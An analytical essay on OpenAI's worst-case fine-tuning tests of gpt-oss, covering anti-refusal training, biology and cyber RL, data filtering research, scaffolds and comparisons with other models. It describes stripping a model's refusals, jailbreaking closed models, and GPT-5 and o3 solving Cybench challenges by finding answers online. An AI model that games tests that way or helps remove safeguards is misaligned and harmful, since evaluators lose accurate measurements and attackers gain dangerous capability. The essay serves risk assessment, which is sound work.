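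This reanalysis strengthens the case for written tests, because errors that such tests can detect hindered people in a real laboratory. It also makes the trial less reassuring about newer models, because Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled participants in 2025.

AI has had a clearer effect on work that people do at a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites a study of eight sets of digital tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet. The UK's AI Security Institute found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. Writing a feasible protocol is an important step, but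 most participants in the Cambridge trial failed at a later step or never reached it.

None of these studies tested the biology version of gpt-oss. The closest evidence is the Cambridge trial, whose participants could use o3, the main model that gpt-oss was compared with. It suggests that access to a model of roughly that strength did not make many novices competent virologists within eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate "worst-case frontier risk", a phrase they take from the OpenAI paper, because better tools and more skilled users could get more out of the models.

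OpenAI could not have used the results in any case, because the trial ended 17 days after the release of gpt-oss. One of the trial's co-authors, writing for METR (2026), put its cost at $1.9 million and said it took a team of four more than a year. The co-author proposed running such trials about twice a year and relying on written tests in between, but acknowledged that this works only if the developer can still tighten its safeguards after a trial, which OpenAI cannot do for gpt-oss.

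Developers still use quicker substitutes. In a test described in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection gave ten people its Beam model and ten people a rival, Kimi K3, and asked them to plan the reconstruction of a virus without doing any laboratory work. Reflection concluded that neither model materially helped novices, but the analysis had no group working without AI and the results were not statistically significant. The company has begun laboratory trials for its more capable models.

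## Training the biology version and what it gained

OpenAI made the biology version by training a near-final gpt-oss-120b further with RL, using a web browser and a mixture of biology tasks. The model could already search the web, but Wallace and colleagues wanted it to browse better because OpenAI's earlier work had shown that browsing substantially raised scores on tests of biological risk. During training, the model alternated between reasoning, searching and reading the results.

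### The training data

| Source | Contents |
|---|---|
| Public biology sets | Biology questions from GPQA; biology and chemistry questions from WMDP, a benchmark of harmless questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge; DNA cloning problems from LAB-Bench; BioLP-bench, on understanding laboratory protocols |
| OpenAI's own sets | A biology translation set; a set for brainstorming about tacit knowledge, made with Gryphon Scientific; multiple-choice questions on the names, reactions and structures of organic molecules |
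| Synthetic set | Protocols from the internet into which o3 had inserted errors |
| Browsing sets | Tasks that OpenAI had used to train Deep Research, its tool for long web searches |
| Anti-refusal sets | The data that had taught gpt-oss to comply with unsafe requests |

The synthetic set targeted finding faults in protocols, the skill on which the model had fallen furthest short of experts in early experiments. METR had also recommended training data closer to ProtocolQA. Having o3 insert errors for gpt-oss to find is an easy way to make RL tasks, because each inserted error serves as the answer key.

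However, o3 could insert only mistakes it could come up with, and a changed line of text is not much like a tissue sample ruined by rough handling. The exercise is therefore closer to ProtocolQA than to TroubleshootingBench.

Other parts of the mixture were also close to the tests. Gryphon helped write both the brainstorming set and two of the four main tests, and ProtocolQA belongs to the same benchmark as the cloning problems. In the model card, OpenAI describes this part of the training as "maximizing capabilities relevant to Preparedness benchmarks". Training so close to the tests could raise scores more than the model's practical usefulness, which makes a low score more convincing. But training a model to be most useful to an attacker might require different data.

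Wallace and colleagues do not give the number of training examples or the computing time, so their effort is hard to compare with the assumed attacker's seven-figure budget.

### Where the gains came from

The paper has scores for four versions of the model. Each column in the table below adds one ingredient to the previous column, and the brackets show the change in percentage points. The Biorisk Tacit Knowledge scores are consensus@32, the accuracy of the most common answer out of 32. The others are pass@1, the accuracy of a single attempt.

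| Test | Released behaviour (%) | Refusals removed (%) | Browsing added (%) | Biology data added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | 0.0 | 62.5 (+62.5) | 66.9 (+4.4) | 71.5 (+4.6) |
| Biorisk Tacit Knowledge | 68.0 | 67.0 (−1.0) | 75.4 (+8.4) | 75.7 (+0.3) |
| ProtocolQA | 26.5 | 22.5 (−4.0) | 25.6 (+3.1) | 28.2 (+2.6) |
| TroubleshootingBench | 23.0 | 23.7 (+0.7) | 24.6 (+0.9) | 25.7 (+1.1) |

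On Gryphon Free Response, 87% of the rise came from removing refusals. Browsing and biology data added about four and a half points each.

Browsing helped most on Biorisk Tacit Knowledge, where the biology data added almost nothing. The gain from browsing is odd because the test covers know-how that rarely appears in print, and it strengthens the suspicion that some of the answers are on the web or can be inferred from what is there. The result also fits the model's limited factual recall, which leaves it a lot to gain from looking facts up. In OpenAI's tests without a browser, gpt-oss-120b correctly answered 16.8% of SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, compared with 23.4% for o4-mini.

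The gains on the two fault-finding tests were small. On ProtocolQA, the biology version scored 5.7 points higher than the anti-refusal version but only 1.7 points higher than the released model, a difference of about two questions out of 108. The total rise on TroubleshootingBench was one or two questions out of 52. Differences of that size could easily be due to chance. Even with training data made for the purpose, the biology version stayed far below the strong-expert scores of 54% on ProtocolQA and 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench.

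Averaged over the four tests, browsing added 4.2 points and the biology data added just over 2. This fits Wallace and colleagues' view that most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding the browser. But the split depends partly on the order of the steps, because browsing came first and so gets credit for any fact the model could have learned from either the web or the biology data. Testing a version with the biology data but no browser would have shown how much the data added alone.

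The scores also don't separate the effect of web access from the effect of extra training in using the web. Anyone who downloads gpt-oss can connect it to a browser, so the result would be easier to repeat if most of the gain came from access alone.

SecureBio's tests show even less sign that the biology data helped. A third-party summary of the conference paper by Wallace and colleagues lists scores on all four tests at the same steps. Adding the biology data changed each score by less than two points, and three of the four fell. On the text-only virology test, the anti-refusal version scored 42.2% and the finished biology version 36.4%. With only 101 questions, that drop may be due to chance. Still, if the training had taught the model broadly useful biology, its scores should have improved somewhat on tests that OpenAI had not helped design.

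### Why voting did not help

OpenAI also tried using more compute per question with consensus@k, which takes a majority vote over k of the model's answers. Wallace and colleagues found that increasing k did not improve the score on Biorisk Tacit Knowledge, and concluded that voting was not an effective way to bring out more ability.

Voting removes mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose a question has four options, and the model picks the right one 50% of the time, a particular wrong one 30% of the time and the other two 10% each. With 32 votes, the right answer wins about nine times in ten. Now suppose the model picks that wrong option 50% of the time and the right one 30%. The vote is then right only about one time in ten, which is worse than a single attempt. More votes make the model's most frequent answer more likely to win, whether or not it is correct. Over a whole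 test, gains on some questions and losses on others can cancel out.

Voting helped the human experts on this test because different people know different things. The 32 attempts all come from the same model, so a fact missing from one attempt is usually missing from all of them. A web search in one attempt might find it, but the other 31 could then outvote the correct answer.

More thinking time has a similar limit. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 models with longer chains of reasoning on two benchmarks that depend heavily on factual knowledge. Accuracy did not rise consistently, and the models often made up more facts.

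OpenAI's result covers only one biology test, although METR had asked for such curves across the biology and cyber evaluations. Simple voting would not work on Gryphon Free Response, because two long answers are never identical. An attacker could instead have a second model choose the best of several answers. Wallace and colleagues list this among the methods that might have raised scores. Outside reviewers recommended applying it to all the tests, but OpenAI declined because it expected little further gain.

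### The comparison with o4-mini

Before the biology training, OpenAI had limited the biology in gpt-oss's training data. It had reused the filters from an earlier model, GPT-4o, to remove hazardous documents, and had cut several biology datasets by about half. An attacker could try to undo both steps by training gpt-oss on the missing material.

Wallace and colleagues estimated the effect of the missing data indirectly, by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, whose training data OpenAI had not cut in the same way. The two models are close in general ability. On GPQA Diamond, a difficult subset of GPQA, OpenAI reports 80.1% for gpt-oss-120b and 81.4% for o4-mini. The team gave o4-mini the same anti-refusal training as gpt-oss and then ran both on biology tests. If the cut had done much damage, gpt-oss should have trailed by more in biology than elsewhere, but the two scored about the same.

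Wallace and colleagues conclude that filtering had not brought any easy gains in safety, and that an attacker might not quickly gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology.

The comparison supports the conclusion about safety better than the conclusion about attackers. The difference Wallace and colleagues report between the two models' data is that the biology sets were halved, which is a mild change. Textbooks, papers and web pages repeat one another, so half of them still contain most of the common facts. Removing every document on a narrow hazardous subject could have a very different effect. Wallace and colleagues do not say whether o4-mini's data had also gone through the hazard filter. If it had, comparing the two models cannot show what that filter achieved.

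The matching scores also have more than one explanation. The filtering may have been too weak to remove much that mattered, in which case an attacker has little to regain because gpt-oss already has the knowledge. That would weaken the case for filtering as a safeguard, but it would make OpenAI's test scores a better guide to the worst case.

Alternatively, the filter may have removed important details that the tests don't cover. An attacker who restored them could make the model more dangerous without raising its scores much. Wallace and colleagues don't rule this out, since they accept that restoring the removed documents might add more than RL did.

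To tell these explanations apart, OpenAI would have had to train the same model twice, with and without the missing data, and test both versions on the subjects the filter targeted. A second full run would have been expensive, which is probably why the company compared gpt-oss with an existing model instead.

### What controlled experiments found about filtering

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the controlled experiment on smaller models. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with the same design but different filtering. Their filter flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list drawn from literature on biological threats. The strict version removed every flagged document, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase. A milder version sent flagged documents from the final phase to a small classifier,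 which let the harmless ones through.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. But they did no better than chance on biology questions from WMDP when they had to judge each answer without seeing the other options. O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filtering had removed. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning the material over 10,000 training steps, whereas safeguards added after training usually fail within several hundred.

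This attack is close to the one OpenAI left out, and the result shows that thorough filtering can work. OpenAI's comparison may have shown no such effect for several reasons. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately erred toward removing too much, while OpenAI has not published how much its filter removed. Their term list also came from a document collection made for WMDP, so the filter closely matched the test. OpenAI's tests include a lot of troubleshooting, which draws on ordinary laboratory biology that a filter for hazardous documents would leave in place.

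A browser also weakens the protection. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. The biology version of gpt-oss can look for such passages itself. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search tool directly, which would limit how much the model adds. This applies more to an expert who knows what to search for than to a novice.

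The resistance is also modest compared with the resources OpenAI assumed an attacker would have. Each attack took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which would cost roughly $70 to $140 at an illustrative price of $2 to $4 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run a short fine-tuning attack could run a much longer one at little extra cost. They think good training data may be the bigger obstacle, noting that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

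Later research has had mixed results. Evo 2 is a model of genetic sequences whose training data left out viruses that infect humans. For Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, researchers fine-tuned it on a small set of related viruses. Within 50 steps, which took less than an hour on one H100 chip, the model could predict sequences from the excluded type of virus about as well as harmless sequences it had trained on. The result shows that related material can quickly fill a gap left by filtering, although predicting genetic sequences is very different from advising someone in a laboratory.

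It is unclear how large that gap was to begin with. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that nobody knows how Evo 2 would have performed without filtering. It also cites work by Rathi and Radford on language models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which filtering reduced the targeted ability more in larger models. If that pattern held at the size of gpt-oss, effective filtering should have noticeably lowered scores on tests of the removed subjects. Finding no such drop would suggest that OpenAI's filtering was weak or that its tests mostly covered other things. This is a long extrapolation, since gpt-oss-120b has more than 60 times as many parameters as the largest of those models.

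There is also a stronger treatment than filtering alone. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on filtered data while repeatedly adjusting them to predict medical text worse. To make a one-billion-parameter model trained this way match an unfiltered one, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone. Glarou and Jaggi used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, so the figure may not carry over to biological threats.

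Together with these experiments, the o4-mini comparison gives more reason to think that OpenAI's data reduction was mild than to think that an attacker would gain nothing from the missing documents.

### How hard OpenAI tried

Critics can reasonably call OpenAI's biology elicitation moderate, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge most of the reasons. They say that their dataset was small and incomplete and that their scaffold was basic, which for biology meant a single model with a browser. They did not try specialist biology software, combinations of several language models, or having one model keep track of a long task and delegate parts of it to others.

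In the most serious of these admissions, Wallace and colleagues write that many harmful capabilities come from "synthesizing world knowledge, rather than reasoning". RL is good at teaching a model to use what it already knows, but it is slow at teaching new facts because it only rewards answers the model produces. OpenAI's results point to the same weakness. Voting did not help, while looking things up raised scores more than biology training did. OpenAI did not try further pre-training on biology documents, which would have addressed this weakness directly.

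In OpenAI's defence, the biology version fell well short of a strong expert on the fault-finding tests, by 25.8 points on ProtocolQA and 10.7 on TroubleshootingBench. Each gap is about ten times what the biology data had added. Somewhat better data or a slightly better scaffold would probably not have closed either one. Higher scores were possible, since o3 did better on both tests, but o3 was the product of a much larger training effort.

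This defence works less well against an attacker who adds knowledge on a large scale, because the small gains from RL are weak evidence of what further pre-training would do. Such an attacker could probably find many of the removed documents on the public web. Even a carefully prepared collection, if it cost as much as the WMDP datasets, would use only a fifth of a $1 million budget.

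## Training the cyber version and why it gained little

OpenAI made the cyber version by giving a near-final gpt-oss-120b more RL, as it had for the biology version, but on hacking puzzles. The gain was again small. The cyber version scored only slightly higher than the original model on the hardest puzzles, and neither could complete an attack on any of five practice networks without help. Wallace and colleagues think general weaknesses in handling long tasks limited the model more than a lack of hacking knowledge. If so, better software around the model might raise its scores without further training.

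### The puzzles and the training

The puzzles were capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, in which the player must find a secret string, the "flag", in a deliberately vulnerable program or system. In a very easy challenge, a web page might check a password with code that the visitor's browser downloads, so the player only has to read the code. Harder ones take several steps, such as working out how a program handles its input and then making it do something its author never intended. CTFs suit RL because a computer can check a flag instantly.

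The team took its challenges from public competitions, and an in-house expert sorted them by the level of skill they required.

| Set | Use |
|---|---|
| High school, collegiate and uncategorised challenges (264 in total) | Training |
| Cybench, a public benchmark of 40 professional-level challenges, minus a few that overlapped with the other sets | Deciding when to stop training |
| Professional challenges | Final test |
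| Five cyber ranges (emulated computer networks) | Final test |

A model that trains for too long on a few hundred puzzles can start to memorise them and get worse at new ones. To avoid this, trainers test it on separate puzzles during training and stop when those scores stop improving. Cybench was a natural choice for these tests, but *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) reports that its challenges come from four competitions, including Sekai CTF. OpenAI had also used Sekai CTF, which is probably where the overlap came from.

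Cybench has only 40 challenges, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. Scores could show that the training had gone badly wrong, but they were too imprecise for reliably choosing the best of several similar snapshots.

During training, the model worked in a Linux terminal with standard tools for testing a system's security. It reasoned in writing, ran a command, read the output and repeated the process. It could also browse the web, where players often publish their solutions after a competition. To keep the model from finding these, Wallace and colleagues had o3 search for every website that carried a solution or the source code for any of the challenges, repeated the search a few times, and blocked all of those sites. They also blocked pages containing a challenge's flag or name, except for a few names that were ordinary security terms. They saw no cheating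 after that.

OpenAI had good reason to be careful about models looking up answers. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined records of models attempting Cybench and found three cases in which GPT-5 had solved a challenge by finding the answer online, and one in which o3 had.

Wallace and colleagues describe the training set's coverage of cryptography puzzles as strong but say it had no examples of real-world zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. CTFs also differ from real attacks in that the solver knows there is a flaw to find. An attacker examining a real system doesn't know whether one exists and has to decide when to give up.

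### The practice networks

The cyber ranges are closer to real operations than the puzzles are. The model has to make a plan, find weaknesses and use them in the right order to reach a goal elsewhere in the network.

| Range | Difficulty | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Online Retailer | Medium | Exploit several weaknesses in a shopping website and move between machines |
| Simple Privilege Escalation | Easy | Find a misconfiguration in a small network and use it to gain more control |
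| Basic C2 | Easy | Establish remote control of an isolated machine |
| Azure SSRF | Easy | Use a flawed web server to obtain cloud credentials, then open a route to another machine |
| Taint Shared Content | Easy | Link a series of simple weaknesses in order |

Even an "easy" range requires either deep knowledge of one technique and a short chain of actions, or shallow knowledge of many techniques and a longer chain. Wallace and colleagues had no human scores, but they expected a cybersecurity professional to solve all five ranges and most of the CTFs. They also note that the ranges are less complex than a real company's systems.

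OpenAI set up each range in three ways. In the normal version, the model received only the goal and a login key. In the other two, it also received either a rough plan or part of the code for a solution.

### The scores

For each CTF, OpenAI ran the model 16 times and reported pass@12, the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. This is usually calculated by averaging over every possible choice of 12 attempts from the 16, so a CTF that the model solves only once counts as 75% solved, and one that it solves twice counts as 95%. This score suits estimates of misuse because an attacker can often try again and needs to succeed only once.

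On the professional CTFs, the cyber version did slightly better than the original gpt-oss, but the difference was within the confidence intervals. OpenAI reports that the cyber version scored 3 percentage points below o3. OpenAI left the cyber version out of the results for the easier CTFs because it had trained the model on them.

The intervals understate the real uncertainty. Wallace and colleagues resampled the attempts at each challenge and took the 5th and 95th percentiles of the results, which gives a 90% interval, although they label it 95%. They also kept the set of challenges fixed, so the intervals don't reflect how the models' relative scores might change with different challenges. The training could have had a small benefit, but these results can't show it, and they are also weak evidence that o3 was better at professional CTFs.

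The results were clearer on the ranges, where every model, including o3, scored 0% in the normal version. OpenAI ran 30 attempts for each test, so a model that never succeeded on a range could still have a success rate of up to about 9.5% there. A rate that high looks unlikely, though, because several models failed on all five ranges.

It is less clear whether the models solved any scenarios with hints. Wallace and colleagues write that all models scored 0% "unless they were given hints", which implies that some hinted attempts succeeded. But OpenAI states in the model card that no model could solve any scenario "unaided or with hints". The two documents came out on the same day and describe the same five ranges.

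The discrepancy matters because a hint in this test was a rough plan of attack. If a model can carry out a plan but can't come up with one, a competent hacker could supply the plan and leave the rest to the model. High capability in cybersecurity is about removing bottlenecks in an attacker's work, so that would be relevant even if the model could do nothing alone. If the model failed when given the plan, as OpenAI's version implies, it would be much less useful to that hacker.

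### Why the training helped so little

In biology, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding a browser. Wallace and colleagues found that neither helped much in cybersecurity, where the original gpt-oss had no refusals to remove.

The model had a browser but seldom used it. According to an automated classifier, even the finished cyber version didn't try to browse in 74% of runs, and browsing turned up something useful for the task only 4% of the time. If that 4% is a share of all runs, browsing helped in about one in seven of the runs where the model tried it.

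These figures may understate how much a browser would help an attacker. The team had to block whole websites to keep the solutions hidden, and some of those sites probably also had general explanations of the techniques. Searching the web is also more useful for attacking real software than for solving a puzzle invented for a competition, because companies and researchers publish descriptions of known flaws in real software.

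Most of the failures the team observed had little to do with security knowledge. The model wasted time on commands that took too long to run and misunderstood the time limits on its tools. It also used those tools incorrectly, gave up on promising approaches, and sometimes guessed the flag instead of continuing to search. On the ranges, it used the hints too little.

Given the model's earlier RL, Wallace and colleagues weren't surprised that training on a few hundred more challenges made little difference. Their explanation fits the failures they describe, but the training set may also have been too small. RL can correct habits such as guessing too early and mismanaging time, because they lower scores. A much larger and more varied set than the 264 challenges used might have corrected them. The experiment doesn't show whether the model or the training data limited the gains.

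Later results support the broader idea that general skill matters a lot. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) sees cyberattack capability as increasingly a by-product of better autonomy and programming.

### The other methods OpenAI tried

The team also tried a few alternatives to RL. One was supervised fine-tuning, in which it trained gpt-oss to imitate successful runs by an internal predecessor of o3. *CTF-Dojo* uses a similar method, and the approach is established. Imitation can work badly if the examples are very different from what the model would write itself, so the team also tried having gpt-oss reword the examples before training. Neither the original nor the reworded examples improved the scores.

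Partly in response to the outside reviewers, the team also tested a method it calls internal best-of-k. At each step, gpt-oss generated several possible commands and then chose the one that looked best. This improved results only slightly. The method depends on the model's judgement, and a model that tends to abandon good approaches may not recognise the best one.

Wallace and colleagues report that none of their additional methods gained more than four percentage points or brought gpt-oss up to the level of o3. OpenAI is more cautious in the model card, where it describes its CTF results as likely lower bounds and warns that extra scaffolding or better elicitation "could substantially increase observed performance".

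### How many attempts would it take?

An attacker can also keep the same model and run it many more times. Wallace and colleagues estimated how many attempts gpt-oss would need to reach 75% on the professional CTFs. They used this formula:

pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here, p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds and k is the number of attempts. The exponent α describes how much new attempts add. If α is 1, the attempts are independent, and the formula gives the ordinary probability of at least one success. If α is less than 1, the model tends to repeat its earlier mistakes, and k attempts are equivalent to only k^α independent ones.

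OpenAI estimated that reaching 75% would take 367 attempts, but didn't report p or α. Suppose p is 10%. To reach 75%, the chance that every attempt fails has to fall to 25%. If attempts were independent, that would take ln 0.25 ÷ ln 0.9, or about 13.2, so 14 attempts would be enough. For 367 attempts to be worth only 13.2 independent ones at that p, α has to be ln 13.2 ÷ ln 367, or about 0.44.

| Attempts | Score with independent attempts (α = 1) | Score with repeated mistakes (α = 0.436) |
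|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 12 | 72% | 27% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 54% |
| 367 | Over 99.9% | 75% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 88% |

At this value of α, the attacker needs almost five times as many attempts to get the benefit of doubling the number of independent attempts. A lower p would mean the attempts were less alike. If p were 5%, for instance, α would be about 0.56.

In the caption to their graph, the researchers give a different target, saying that gpt-oss would need hundreds of attempts to reach 50%, which they call professional human level. This doesn't fit the formula. If a number of independent attempts gives a 50% chance of success, doubling it halves the failure rate again and gives 75%. So if 367 attempts are enough for 75%, then 50% takes at most 184, and only about 75 in the example above. The human level is also puzzling, since Wallace and colleagues say elsewhere that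 they have no human baseline for these tests.

The larger problem is that the estimate extrapolates far beyond the data. OpenAI ran only 16 attempts per challenge in its main CTF tests, and 367 is about 23 times that. The formula also assumes that the model will eventually solve every challenge if it keeps trying, but it may be unable to solve some of them.

In *CyberEvolver*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) ran four other open models 16 times on each of several sets of hacking tasks. Going from 4 attempts to 16 raised the average success rate by 1.4%. On one set of university-level CTFs, DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 14.5% of the challenges with 1 attempt, 19.4% with 4 and 20.3% with 16. OpenAI's formula, fitted to the first two figures, predicts nearly 26% for 16 attempts. gpt-oss may behave differently, but if its scores level off in the same way, 367 attempts would not be enough, and possibly no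 number would be.

Even if 367 attempts are enough, they are practical only for some kinds of attack. Wallace and colleagues give the example of a well-funded group searching open-source code for vulnerabilities on its own computers, where nobody else sees the failures. At an assumed $1 per attempt, the group would spend $367 on each target, which is very little for a seven-figure budget. Repeated failures on someone else's live system are likely to attract attention, so this approach suits an attacker trying to stay hidden poorly. The attacker also needs to recognise which attempt worked. In a CTF, finding the flag confirms success, and some real attacks have an equally clear sign, such as gaining access to a machine.

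### Better scaffolds without new weights

If the main problems are poor time management and giving up too early, an attacker might gain more by changing the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and organises its work. A scaffold can stop a command that runs too long, record approaches to revisit, or divide a task among several copies of the model. OpenAI used a simple scaffold with a terminal and a browser, although Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that more elaborate ones had helped earlier researchers.

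The evidence for this from other models is fairly strong. In the CyberEvolver system, a model starts with a deliberately minimal scaffold. After a failed attempt, it summarises what happened, diagnoses the failure, and rewrites parts of the scaffold before trying again. It can change its general strategy, its rules for using the terminal, how it processes output, and a library of instructions for particular techniques. The system produces several revised scaffolds at a time and continues with those that seem to have progressed furthest.

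With at most 16 attempts per target and no change to the weights, this method raised the share of tasks solved by an average of 13.6 percentage points compared with 16 attempts using the unchanged scaffold. The gains ranged from 5 to 39.3 points. The largest was for Qwen3-235B on 33 security-testing tasks, where its success rate rose from 24.3% to 63.6%. Fan and colleagues also describe a competition puzzle that only 4.1% of 1,096 teams had solved. The model spent its first attempt on dead ends, but after three rounds of changes it found the right approach and solved the puzzle in 18 steps.

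The improvement is far larger than the four-point gain from OpenAI's extra methods. The comparison isn't exact, because the system also uses computing power to diagnose failures, and a minimal scaffold leaves a lot of room for improvement. But OpenAI's scaffold was basic too, and the failures OpenAI reported were of the kind this method tries to fix.

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) also reports that GPT-5's performance varied with the scaffold. In ARTEMIS, where a supervisor directs a group of sub-agents, it outperformed half of the human participants. In Codex, OpenAI's general coding tool, it outperformed only two, and in a third scaffold, CyAgent, it did worse than every other participant and system. ARTEMIS could work for more than ten hours, longer than the other scaffolds could.

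Scaffolds don't always make so much difference. In *CyberPersistBench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol had a success rate of 42.4% with a basic scaffold and 44.8% with OpenAI's Codex, although the second figure leaves out tasks that Codex's safety policies blocked. In Fan and colleagues' tests, some scaffolds that experts had designed for a particular benchmark did worse than the minimal one. To help, a scaffold has to address weaknesses the model actually has, and a stronger model may have fewer of them.

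An attacker also has more time to experiment than a developer preparing a release. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* that most audits of leading models don't account for attackers' freedom to adapt their methods, especially when they can easily verify success. This criticism applies to the cyber half of OpenAI's study, where the team put serious effort into training the model but only modest effort into improving how it approached tasks. The results are therefore better evidence of what RL on CTFs can add than of the most gpt-oss can do.

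### What other testers found

Two other organisations have published cyber results for gpt-oss without malicious fine-tuning. CAISI tested the model on Cybench and on CVE-Bench, which uses real software vulnerabilities, but its table of results from late 2025 does not state which size it tested. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) used gpt-oss-120b as a comparison in assessing one of Meta's own open models.

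| Test | Tester | Result for gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | CAISI | 49.5% |
| CVE-Bench | CAISI | 42.2% |
| Cybench | Meta | 27.5% (11 of 40, with ten attempts each) |
| Practice machines from the training site Hack The Box | Meta | 0 of 10 |
| Meta's private software-exploitation challenges | Meta | 2 of 12 |

The two Cybench scores are 22 points apart, even though Meta counted a challenge as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. Meta used a minimal scaffold with two tools and limited each attempt to 15 minutes, which it said was long enough for nearly all successes. It also had models write their commands as ordinary text. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to call tools in a special format and says using that format properly is critical for the best results, so Meta's set-up may have put the model at a disadvantage. Differences in scoring could also account for part of the gap. Even so, the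 gap suggests that how someone runs gpt-oss can matter more than OpenAI's cyber training did.

Meta also noticed what it called "soft refusals" in several runs, where gpt-oss gave general advice on how to solve a challenge but didn't carry out the steps. A count of refusals could miss this behaviour, and removing it might raise the model's scores. If soft refusals had been common in OpenAI's own tests, its anti-refusal version should have scored higher, but Wallace and colleagues report no meaningful benefit.

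On longer tasks, Meta's results agree with OpenAI's. For the Hack The Box machines, Meta told the models which kinds of vulnerability were present and which steps to take. When a model failed a step, Meta gave it the answer so it could attempt the next one. Even with this help, gpt-oss completed an average of 41.9% of the steps and did not fully break into any machine. A better scaffold might improve these results, but the improvement would have to be large before the model could run whole operations against well-defended targets.

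CAISI's results are less favorable to OpenAI. CAISI tested gpt-oss on real vulnerabilities, which the cyber version's training didn't include, and it succeeded on about two in five. It also scored higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, a leading earlier open model, by 14 points on Cybench and 6.2 on CVE-Bench. Wallace and colleagues used o3 as their only cybersecurity comparison, so they didn't measure how much gpt-oss would add to the cyber abilities of open models. A few months later, CAISI found that a newer open model, Kimi K2 Thinking, scored higher than gpt-oss on CVE-Bench but lower on Cybench.

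### How far cyber capability has moved

OpenAI's description of the field quickly went out of date. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues wrote that leading models struggled to carry out complex operations from start to finish. By July 2026, GPT-5.5 was solving 94.1% of the hard variant of Cybench at $1.16 per solved challenge, and the cheaper DeepSeek v4 Flash was solving 86.4%, according to *Beyond Success Rate* (2026). The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 had also become the second model, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, to complete a simulated attack on a company network, though the network had no active defences.

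Open models have improved too. In mid-2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best of them 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The leading open model in those tests, GLM-5.2, did about as well on short tasks as the strongest closed models of February 2026, the month OpenAI first deployed a model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

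GLM-5.2 still had trouble with long operations. On a 32-step range, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched a strong closed model up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that it can't tell from such a result whether a model lacks the security skill for the next step or the general ability to sustain a long task. The same uncertainty applies to OpenAI's explanation for gpt-oss, although its researchers also looked at how individual runs failed.

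The largest change came with Astra, a closed OpenAI model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical capability, the level above High. On 1 September, it confirmed the designation in *Path to Astra*, the first time it had placed any model at that level. A model qualifies as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

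In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them to run commands on the underlying computer. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections, and planned to give a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber functions first.

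Those results provide little information about gpt-oss, whose weights have not changed, but they show that a reassuring comparison with "existing frontier models" can soon become outdated. Open models had not reached Astra's level when AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3. It set a new high among open models but remained far behind the leading US models on offensive tasks. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with exploit development or offensive operations, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

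## How gpt-oss compared with o3 and with other open models

Biology training raised gpt-oss's scores only slightly, but even a small rise could matter if it made the model more capable than anything else an attacker could get. Wallace and colleagues therefore ran the biology tests on several other models. They gave these comparisons more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because a developer can do little about an open model once people have it. On OpenAI's own four tests, the biology-trained version averaged about five points below o3 and four points above the best of the open models. Results varied a lot between tests, and the lead over the open models depends on how OpenAI set up the comparison.

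### What each model stood for

OpenAI used o3 as a reference point for capability, since it had already judged o3 to be below High, and as a stand-in for what attackers can already get out of a closed model. Attackers can jailbreak such a model, which means wording a request so that the model fails to refuse, or they can split a dangerous question into several that look harmless. Wallace and colleagues gave a browser to a version of o3 that OpenAI had trained not to refuse, and treated its scores as an upper limit on what an attacker could extract, rather than testing each method separately. For cybersecurity they used the ordinary o3, because it refused only 0.7% of the time.

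OpenAI's o3 was a demanding standard for comparison. METR describes it as close to OpenAI's High threshold and notes that it beat the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. If OpenAI was right to classify o3 as below High, a model that falls short of o3 is also below High.

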